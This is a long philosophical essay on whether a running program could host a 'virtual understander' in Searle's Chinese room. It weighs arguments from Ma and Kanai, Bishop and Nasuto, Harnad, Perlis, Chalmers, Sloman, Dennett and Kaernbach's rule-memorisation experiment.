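Ma and Kanai apply the tests to a Hopfield network, a set of simple connected units that settles into patterns stored in its connections. Suppose the connections among four switches store the pattern up, up, down, down. If someone flips one switch, the other three push it back, but if someone flips three, the network settles into the opposite pattern. Renaming the switches, and their connections to match, changes none of this, so the stored patterns pass the relabelling test. The switches also constrain one another and react to interference in a characteristic way, so the network passes the intervention test. Ma and Kanai don't think the network is conscious, because it has no model of itself and lacks other features that theories of consciousness require.

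A lookup table that gives the same outputs fails the test because altering its physical states reveals no stored patterns and no correction of errors. Block's conversational jukebox would fail for the same reason, which is the result a defender of a virtual understander wants.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) shows why outputs cannot settle the matter. It discusses an earlier construction of Kanai and Ma's, which counts two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs. Once someone has chosen what counts as an input and an output, this grouping doesn't depend on an observer, but it captures only behaviour. If Chalmers's two machines printed their 0s at the same moments, it would give them the same structure, although only one of them looks for divisors. Independence from observers is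 therefore fairly easy to get, but it isn't enough to distinguish a mind from an imitation of one. For this reason, the paper adds internal measurements and interventions.

Ma and Kanai's third case is a standard chatbot built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. The activity inside the network is temporary, and anything that lasts is stored in the conversation text, an external memory or the network's fixed weights. They conclude that, however complicated each burst of activity may be, the chatbot has no set of variables that continue to sustain one another from one session to the next, so it fails the test of mutual constraint on that timescale.

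The restriction to that timescale matters because, within a conversation, each new word depends on the words before it, including the chatbot's own. Whether to count the stored text as part of the system is a choice about where to draw its boundary. The same choice arises in Searle's original room, where the man keeps his intermediate results on paper. If the paper counts as part of that system, it is hard to see why the stored text shouldn't count as part of the chatbot. It is also unclear whether understanding has to last between sessions, since people who can no longer form new memories may still understand the sentence they are hearing.

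### The rejoinder

Mark Bishop and Slawomir Nasuto, who have long criticised computational theories of the mind, defended Lerchner in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026). They were replying to an earlier statement by Kanai, whose slogan was "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They don't discuss the three tiers, but their main objection applies to the tiers.

They agree with Kanai that voltages affect other voltages whatever anyone thinks. But a functionalist says that any system with the right organisation would be conscious, and that organisation is a type that many different systems could share. They argue that a type is an abstraction even if every system that belongs to it is concrete. Constraining the type by tying it closely to causes makes it narrower but no less abstract, they argue, so someone still has to determine which systems belong to it.

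The argument proves too much, because every general term picks out a type, including "kidney", "storm" and "weighs one kilogram". People decide what these words mean, but they don't decide which objects weigh one kilogram. The objection would also apply to Bishop and Nasuto's own view that consciousness depends on metabolism and on a system continually producing and maintaining its own parts, since that is also a type of organisation, shared by bacteria and elephants.

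They try to avoid this by saying that each case of consciousness is identical with a particular physical process. But to find out whether something is conscious, they would ask whether it is "the relevant process", and they need a general description to say which processes are relevant. If they can use such a description without making consciousness depend on a mapmaker, so can Ma and Kanai.

Bishop and Nasuto also repeat the point that one gate can compute "and" or "or" depending on the labels. They add in a note that a more complex system allows fewer consistent readings, though they think its computation remains relative to a choice of threshold. Their better example is a chess program connected to a strip of coloured lights as an art installation. The program runs as before, but its moves now determine the colours. They conclude that what a program is doing depends entirely on how people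 use it.

What a computer is for does depend on how people interpret it. But if someone connected the output of a Chinese-speaking machine to coloured lights, the machine's parts would go on affecting one another in the same way. If there was an understander before, it is natural to say that it is still there and that nobody can make out its answers.

Their other reply to Kanai is that two systems could have the same causal organisation although only one of them has anything at stake. They argue that hunger matters to an animal because the animal has to keep itself alive, whereas nothing matters to a machine that engineers build and repair. They report an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues used living rat neurons, grown on electrodes, to control a small robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but the system showed no sign of agency or understanding.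 They also appeal to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that in an organism the whole produces and maintains each part, and to Aloisius Louie, who gave a mathematical proof that a system has this kind of closure completely or not at all.

The rat neurons are weak evidence, because a functionalist would also expect a small culture without a brain's organisation to understand nothing. Louie's result distinguishes organisms from mechanisms, but it doesn't show that only organisms understand. Feeling hungry may well require having something at stake, but it is less obvious why knowing what the Chinese word for "hungry" means should require it. Bishop and Nasuto could be right about this, but then a virtual understander would be impossible because it isn't alive, not because its program needs someone to interpret it.

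### Could the understander interpret itself?

If the critics are right that symbols need an interpreter, a defender might suggest that the virtual understander, the Chinese speaker that the program creates, interprets them. That speaker would treat the machine's states as symbols, so no outside observer would have to.

Put this way, the suggestion is circular. The speaker exists only if the program is running, the program is running only if someone interprets the machine's states, and the only person available to interpret them is the speaker. The interpretation could therefore never begin, because it would require a speaker who does not yet exist.

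Engineers might interpret the machine's states until the speaker existed, and the speaker might then take over from them. The computation that produces the speaker would then not depend on the speaker already existing. But Searle would deny that the engineers' interpretation could bring a speaker into existence. The speaker would also have to regard certain voltages as 0s and 1s, although it might never have heard of voltages, whereas people speak Chinese without interpreting their neurons or even knowing that they have any.

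According to *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), a purely syntactic system could acquire meaning only through a process that involves no desires, beliefs, attention or other states that are already about something. So the system can't acquire meaning by interpreting itself, since it would already need a mind to do that. The condition still allows a process in which parts of the machine sort and use one another's states without understanding them. Lerchner relies on this general kind of process when he says that an organism's metabolism divides up its surroundings without choosing to.

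Rapaport's theory offers another way to end the regress of interpretation. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he thinks we understand one set of things in terms of another, as a student might understand Chinese words in terms of English ones. This can't go on for ever, so we must understand some set in its own terms. Rapaport locates that set in the head, where internal representations of outside things give other internal symbols something to refer to.

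This avoids the circularity by providing a starting point, but it doesn't show that the starting point amounts to understanding. The parts of a thermostat also respond to one another without an interpreter, and we needn't say that the thermostat understands itself in its own terms. Rapaport has to explain what a richer network has that a thermostat lacks.

Searle also needs some states to have meaning without an interpreter. When someone hears the word "hamburger" and thinks of a hamburger, the thought is about hamburgers even if nobody interprets it. So he has to hold that a machine's states need an interpreter while a brain's don't, and the demand for an interpreter cannot explain that difference.

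## Whether a virtual understander is real or only attributed

Suppose the defender is right that a machine can run a program whether or not anyone interprets it. Talk of a Chinese speaker could still be only a convenient way of describing the machine.

The word "virtual" fits either view. Virtual memory is disk space that a computer uses as if it were extra memory chips, and a program really can get back what it stores there. But in ordinary speech "virtual" often means imitation, as in a virtual sea, which can't make anyone wet. Defenders of the virtual mind reply think a virtual understander is real, as virtual memory is, while their opponents think it is only an imitation.

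### Did Searle rule out a second mind?

Perlis and Harnad argued about this in the 1992 symposium by Hayes and colleagues. Hayes denied there that the man runs the program at all, but Perlis accepted that he does. Perlis said that, on the theory Searle was attacking, a mind arises at a virtual level from lower-level activity that isn't itself mental. The man works at the lower level, so the theory already implies that he will notice nothing. To refute it, Searle would have to show that there is no mind at the higher level either, and Perlis could find no argument for that, only Searle's opinion. He thought the room added nothing, because Searle could just as well have pointed at a computer and declared that manipulating symbols isn't understanding.

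Perlis objected only to the claim that Searle had disproved the computational theory. He thought the theory might be implausible and still be true, and he did not claim to have shown that there is a second mind.

Harnad replied that Searle's argument was never meant as a proof. In his version, the conclusion is that neither Searle nor anyone or anything else in him would understand Chinese while he ran the program. Harnad conceded that this is a judgement about what is plausible, since it is logically possible that Searle would acquire a second mind without knowing it. But nobody can prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, and we are still right to conclude that it doesn't.

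Harnad thought the man's answers gave no reason to suspect that anything understood Chinese, even if they would convince a native speaker. For him, a "virtual mind" is only a symbol system that people can interpret, consistently and in detail, as if it had a mind. His reply to Dyer, *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (Harnad, 1990), compares believers in such minds to someone who reads a message in tea leaves and, when challenged, defends the reading by reading more from the same leaves. He admits that a program differs from tea leaves, because the interpretation keeps working for as long as the conversation lasts. But symbol systems by definition support a consistent interpretation, he says, so this can't also be evidence that one of them has a mind. Dyer had credited his imaginary COUNT program with concepts and memories. Harnad thought these were further interpretations of the same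 symbol system and couldn't support one another.

Harnad is right that an interpretation can fit perfectly and still be false. But it can also be true, so he needs separate evidence that nobody in the room understands. He gets it from what he calls "Searle's Periscope". Normally we can't check whether another system has a mind, because we would have to be that system. But if everything that runs the program understands Chinese, then Searle should understand it when he runs the program himself, and he reports that he doesn't.

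Perlis thought this evidence came from the wrong level, since Searle can report only what he is aware of. David Cole had supported this point with a thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which each of his neurons was conscious and aware of firing and of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it quite implausible that this activity produced someone who understood English, but they would be wrong. Cole's example is a better answer to Harnad than the charge of begging the question, because it gives a reason to distrust Harnad's judgement of plausibility.

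Harnad complained that his opponents were always looking for a way to dismiss Searle, the only witness. Hayes said Searle wasn't really running the program, and Perlis said he was at the wrong level. Meanwhile, nothing in the program's output would ever contradict someone who said it had a mind. Harnad proposed encrypting the symbols so that we can't read them, and restoring their meaning only to the extent that a robot connects them with real objects. This would make us less inclined to see a mind in them. But encryption would also turn a letter from a human Chinese speaker into squiggles, even though the writer meant what they wrote.

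Harnad also argued that a second mind was incredible because multiple personality normally results from childhood abuse, not from memorising rules. Hayes answered that nobody has evidence about what memorising such a program would do, since no human being could memorise one. The comparison with a psychiatric disorder is also misleading, because the virtual-mind reply doesn't require the man's personality to split. The second personality would come from the program.

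### Playing chess without knowing it

In the symposium by Hayes and colleagues, Perlis used a more extreme version of Turing's paper machine as an example of a higher level that plainly exists. He imagined a man who makes brilliant chess moves by following rules that mention only grids of pixels and commands to small motors. Perlis thought nobody would deny that a game of chess was going on, though the man wasn't playing it in any interesting sense.

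Harnad did deny it. Somebody has to play chess, he said, and in a chess program "there is nobody home", only symbols that people can interpret as chess. He added that the man's ignorance had nothing to do with levels. Someone given rules about moves and captures wouldn't know he was playing chess either if all the symbols were in Morse code.

Harnad is right about that, since an unfamiliar notation can keep someone from recognizing a game, just as a low level of description can. But his example doesn't help Searle. The moves on the board are the same whether or not the man can read the notation, so his ignorance is no evidence about whether a game is going on.

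The rest of their disagreement depends on what "playing" means. If the man checkmates his opponent, the opponent has lost, whatever either side was thinking, because the rules define checkmate by the positions of the pieces. In that sense, there was a game of chess. If playing also requires wanting to win, somebody has to want it, and Perlis's example doesn't show that anybody does.

Anatoly Dneprov's 1961 Russian story, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the same question about language. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing simple calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The translation exists, and anyone who knows both languages can check it, but the story's hero concludes that the only thinking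 in the stadium was the students' own.

Both examples support part of what Perlis wanted, since they show that many small steps can add up to a game or a translation that the people taking them know nothing about. It doesn't follow that the steps can add up to someone who understands. But Harnad can't use his claim that no one is there to understand as evidence against a virtual understander, because he and Perlis were arguing about that.

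### Simulated fires and simulated planets

Harnad told Perlis that if we stop distinguishing between really having a property and being interpretable as having it, we will have to stop distinguishing between real and simulated fires. A program can calculate how flames would spread through a house, but nothing burns when it runs. Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, describes a computer model of the solar system that predicts the planets' positions far into the future. The model contains no gravity, and nothing in it moves. He calls such a model a "symbolic oracle", because people can consult it about the planets although it has none of their properties. A conversation program would also be an oracle. It might predict every word a real pen pal would write without having any of the pen pal's thoughts.

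Chris Langton, a researcher in artificial life, suggested a more ambitious simulation to Harnad. It would start from the conditions on Earth when life evolved and run until it had produced animals, people, and eventually Langton and Harnad having this conversation. Harnad accepted, for the sake of argument, that every property of the real world would have a counterpart in the simulation. He still denied that anything in it would be alive, because he held that even a perfect description of a thing is not the thing itself.

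These examples are less like the Chinese room than they seem. A simulated fire gives off no heat, but the people outside the room receive real Chinese sentences that answer their questions, so the missing heat has no obvious counterpart in the room. This doesn't prove that there is understanding behind the sentences, since a recording can also produce real sentences.

The line between simulating something and making another one isn't always clear. An artificial heart pumps blood, though it is made of plastic and metal, and people walk on artificial legs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers proposed in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind* that a simulation of something is another real case of it if the relevant property is an organisational invariant, which means that the property depends only on the system's functional organisation.

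One way to test a property is to ask whether it would survive if each part of a system were replaced with a part made of something else that affects its neighbours in the corresponding way. Being on fire would not survive, because nothing would get hot if circuits exchanging signals replaced the wood and the oxygen. Sorting names into alphabetical order would. Photosynthesis and addition, which Lerchner contrasts, differ in the same way. Chalmers and Harnad can therefore agree about fires and planets while disagreeing about minds.

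### Does understanding depend only on organisation?

Chalmers argued that conscious experience is an organisational invariant, and his argument can be adapted to understanding. Suppose surgeons replace the neurons of a Chinese-speaking woman one at a time with tiny circuits that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. She still orders meals, explains jokes and corrects other people's grammar as well as before. If she understands nothing by the end, either her understanding vanished when a single neuron was replaced or it faded gradually while her behaviour stayed the same, and both are hard to believe.

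Searle thought something like the second outcome was possible. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he imagined a patient who feels himself going blind as the chips go in and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describing what is in front of him. By hypothesis, though, the patient's remaining neurons are firing just as they would have fired before the operation. Searle believed that brain activity causes our thoughts, so he would have to explain what causes the patient's alarm.

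The replacement argument is persuasive, but it applies only to systems that copy the organisation of a brain in great detail. It gives no reason to think that a program that produces fluent conversation in an entirely different way would understand anything. Which theory of meaning is correct also affects whether understanding depends only on organisation. It probably does if meaning comes from connections among a system's states, but if meaning also requires links to the world, the relevant organisation has to include some of the system's surroundings.

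In his 1980 article, Searle said that any mechanism capable of producing intentionality, the property of being about something, must have causal powers equal to the brain's. This is trivially true, as he intended. An aeroplane must match a bird's power to stay in the air, but it doesn't need feathers. The brain has many causal powers, and Searle's principle leaves open whether the ones that matter for understanding belong to its chemistry or to its organisation.

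Harnad had a different reason for thinking that a mind can't be a matter of interpretation. He argued that if we had a complete and true physical description of a living thing, it would make no sense to ask whether it was really alive or only behaved as if it were. But with such a description of something that has a mind, we could still wonder why it has any experience at all. He concluded that having a mind involves an extra fact that the physical description doesn't explain.

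Harnad's comparison with the simulated solar system is less convincing because, on his own account, no physical inspection could show that a program has no mind. We know that the simulated planets don't move because motion is physical and we can look for it. Harnad pointed out that gravity is also unobservable, and that the simulation has none. But gravity has effects that instruments can measure, so we can check that it is missing. To show that a mind is missing, he has to return to Searle's report from inside the room.

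Jack Copeland noticed another mistake that the fire example exposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates. But Searle also imagined the man simulating a network of neurons, and inferred from the man's ignorance of Chinese that the network wouldn't understand Chinese either. This is like inferring that real fires aren't hot because simulated fires aren't.

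### Can a program cause anything?

If a virtual understander is real, it should affect what happens. At a minimum, the answers in Chinese should be its answers. In his 1990 address, Searle argued that a running program has no causal powers except those of the hardware, because it has no existence beyond the hardware.

Searle saw that this conflicts with how people talk about computers. If a key does one thing in the text editor vi and another in emacs, we explain what happened by saying which program was running. He answered that such explanations really refer to the programmer's intentions. He compared them to saying that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*.

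The comparison with a printed novel doesn't work, because the words on a novel's first page don't cause the words on its last. If a printer changes the first sentence, the ending stays the same, whereas changing a setting in a running text editor alters what the next keypress does. A programmer's intentions also can't explain a fault that no programmer intended.

Aaron Sloman, one of the first to suggest the virtual-mind reply, argued in later work that events in virtual machines are real causes. For example, when a writer inserts a word in a word processor, a line becomes too long, a paragraph moves to the next page, and an index entry changes from 41 to 42. In his view, these events cause one another as well as physical events, such as changes in the light from the screen. The computer might even move the text to a different part of its memory meanwhile without affecting the result, because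 its designers ensured that the relations among lines, paragraphs and pages would survive such moves.

A critic could say that the voltages in the circuits are enough to produce everything on the screen, so the paragraph itself causes nothing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a well-known argument of this kind about mental states that depend on brain states.

One reply draws on interventionist theories of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl helped to develop. On these theories, X causes Y if changing X, without affecting Y by some other route, would change Y. Suppose that a Chinese-speaking machine has a record that it ate dumplings for breakfast. If an engineer changes the record to noodles, the machine will give a different answer when asked what it had for breakfast. If the engineer instead copies the record to another chip and updates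 the rest of the program to use the copy, the answer stays the same even though the voltages are in a different place. The answer therefore depends on what the record contains and not on which chip stores it.

One complaint is that nobody can change the record without changing some voltages, so the experiment never isolates the record's own contribution. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued that Woodward's original definition, strictly applied, ruled out causes of this kind. Woodward then revised the definition so that an experimenter doesn't have to hold fixed the things that make up the cause. This revision seems reasonable, since a bag's weight can break a shelf even though nobody can change that weight without changing what is in the bag.

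The test gives good reason to believe that a running program has real states, not just voltages described in other terms. But a thermostat's setting also passes the test, so passing it doesn't show that the record is a belief about breakfast or that the belief belongs to anyone.

### Would the same argument apply to brains?

Searle's argument about programs also threatens his own view of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that lower-level brain processes cause conscious states, and that these states are higher-level features of the brain. On that view, a desire for a hamburger doesn't exist apart from the brain. If programs can't cause anything because they don't exist apart from the hardware, then desires can't cause anything either, and wanting a hamburger can't cause someone to go to a restaurant.

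Searle would not have accepted this. He often compared consciousness to the liquidity of water, which no single molecule has but which still explains why water pours. A defender can say the same about the machine's record of its breakfast. Searle could separate the two cases only by repeating that programs are observer-relative, and that reply fails if running a program is an objective fact.

The physicist Roger Penrose imagined the population of India doing a program's processing, and found it very implausible that a "disembodied" understanding could accompany their work without affecting their own consciousness. But a virtual understander would be no more disembodied than the paragraph in the word processor, which always depends on some circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ordinary minds aren't simply identical with physical objects either. A person may weigh 150 pounds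 and a computer may have stereo speakers, but it would be odd to say that the person's mind weighs 150 pounds or that a mind running on the computer has speakers.

The encyclopedia also raises a problem about what understanding could do for an animal if Searle is right. He allowed that a machine might behave just like a person in every situation without understanding anything. Natural selection favours creatures for what they do, so it apparently couldn't favour those that understand over those that merely behave as if they did. The encyclopedia concludes that genuine understanding would then have no effects at all, which goes too far. An electric pump could replace the heart muscle, but in an animal the muscle still does the pumping. Similarly, Searle can say that understanding is how brains produce intelligent behaviour, even if a machine could produce it in another way.

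### Dennett on attribution

Dennett rejected the choice between a real understander and an attributed one, because he thought that attributing beliefs to anyone is just a way of predicting what they will do. We work out what something ought to believe and want in its situation, then expect it to act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. Anyone who plays chess against a computer does this when they expect it to protect its queen.

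In one of Dennett's examples, a rival of a chess program's designer remarked that the program thinks it should get its queen out early. The program's code contains no such statement. Harnad counted the remark among the interpretations that people project onto their machines. Dennett thought it was true, because it describes a real tendency in how the program plays, and an opponent who knows about that tendency can set a trap.

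On Dennett's view, whether something has beliefs is an objective matter, because predictions based on attributing beliefs to it can fail. He imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics alone. They could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares. But unless they also saw him as wanting the shares, they would miss the fact that many quite different movements would have placed the same order, a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

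On Dennett's view, the Chinese room contains two believers, because the man's beliefs are useless for predicting the answers in Chinese, while the beliefs that come from the program predict them very well. The second believer, the Chinese speaker, has beliefs in the same sense as anybody else. If Dennett is right, it makes no sense to ask whether this speaker really understands or only seems to, as long as the predictions keep succeeding.

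When Searle hears the word "hamburger", he seems to know what it means without predicting anything about his own behaviour. Dennett thought it was a fundamental mistake to approach the mind from this first-person point of view, but many people would sooner doubt his theory than doubt that they understand their own language. If a virtual understander is as real as we are only because nobody understands anything in the sense Searle had in mind, the positive claim is much less interesting.

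Block's jukebox, the machine that answers from an enormous list in the character of Aunt Bubbles, is also a problem for Dennett's view. For an hour, attributing Aunt Bubbles's beliefs to it predicts its replies perfectly. If understanding is nothing more than successful prediction, the jukebox understands as well as she does during that hour. Dennett could answer that the list is too large to exist, so anything we meet that converses so well must have a much richer organisation. That is a good reason to treat conversation as evidence of organisation. But a defender who says the jukebox would lack understanding because of how it works inside has already given up the idea that only prediction matters.

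A defender of virtual minds would do better to use only part of Dennett's view. If attributing understanding to a machine helps us predict its behavior, that is evidence that the machine contains a certain pattern of causes, which would exist even if no one made the attribution. Whether that pattern amounts to understanding is still a real question, and we can't answer it from successful predictions alone.

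### Kaernbach's experiment

During the symposium, Harnad claimed to have evidence that memorising rules doesn't create a second mind, and Hayes said there was none at all. In 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach published an experiment intended to test the virtual-mind reply.

Kaernbach's participants learned rules for combining letters. They did not know that the letters stood for the numbers in a finite field, a small set of numbers in which adding or multiplying any two gives another number in the set. In a field with five numbers, for example, counting returns to 0 after 4, so 3 plus 4 is 2. If the letters A to E stand for 0 to 4, a participant learns only that D and E give C. Kaernbach first gave people the rules in a table and later had them work from memory, as Searle's man does when he leaves the room. A control group knew that the task was about numbers.

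The uninformed participants mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of what the letters meant. To look for knowledge they might have without being aware of it, Kaernbach compared how long the two groups took over different problems. He assumed that hidden knowledge of the numbers would make the uninformed group's pattern resemble the other group's. The patterns were very similar, but he could explain this by memory load and response priming, in which something a person has just seen or done makes a particular response quicker. Both affect people even when the letters are meaningless to them. He found no sign of hidden knowledge and took the result to support Searle.

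The experiment supports Searle's claim that a person can memorise rules and follow them without learning what the symbols mean, but defenders of the virtual-mind reply already accept that. The result is little evidence either way on whether a second mind exists, because no defender would expect a few rules of arithmetic to create one. The rules supply no memories or opinions, and no way to answer a question about breakfast. Harnad had asked in the symposium whether a virtual mind in him understands the mathematics he does by rote, and a defender can answer no.

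A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. If the uninformed participants had shown hidden knowledge of the numbers, they would most likely have worked out some of the arithmetic without realising it, and the knowledge would have been their own. A proper test would need a program complex enough that the two sides disagree about whether it creates an understander, but no participant could memorise such a program.
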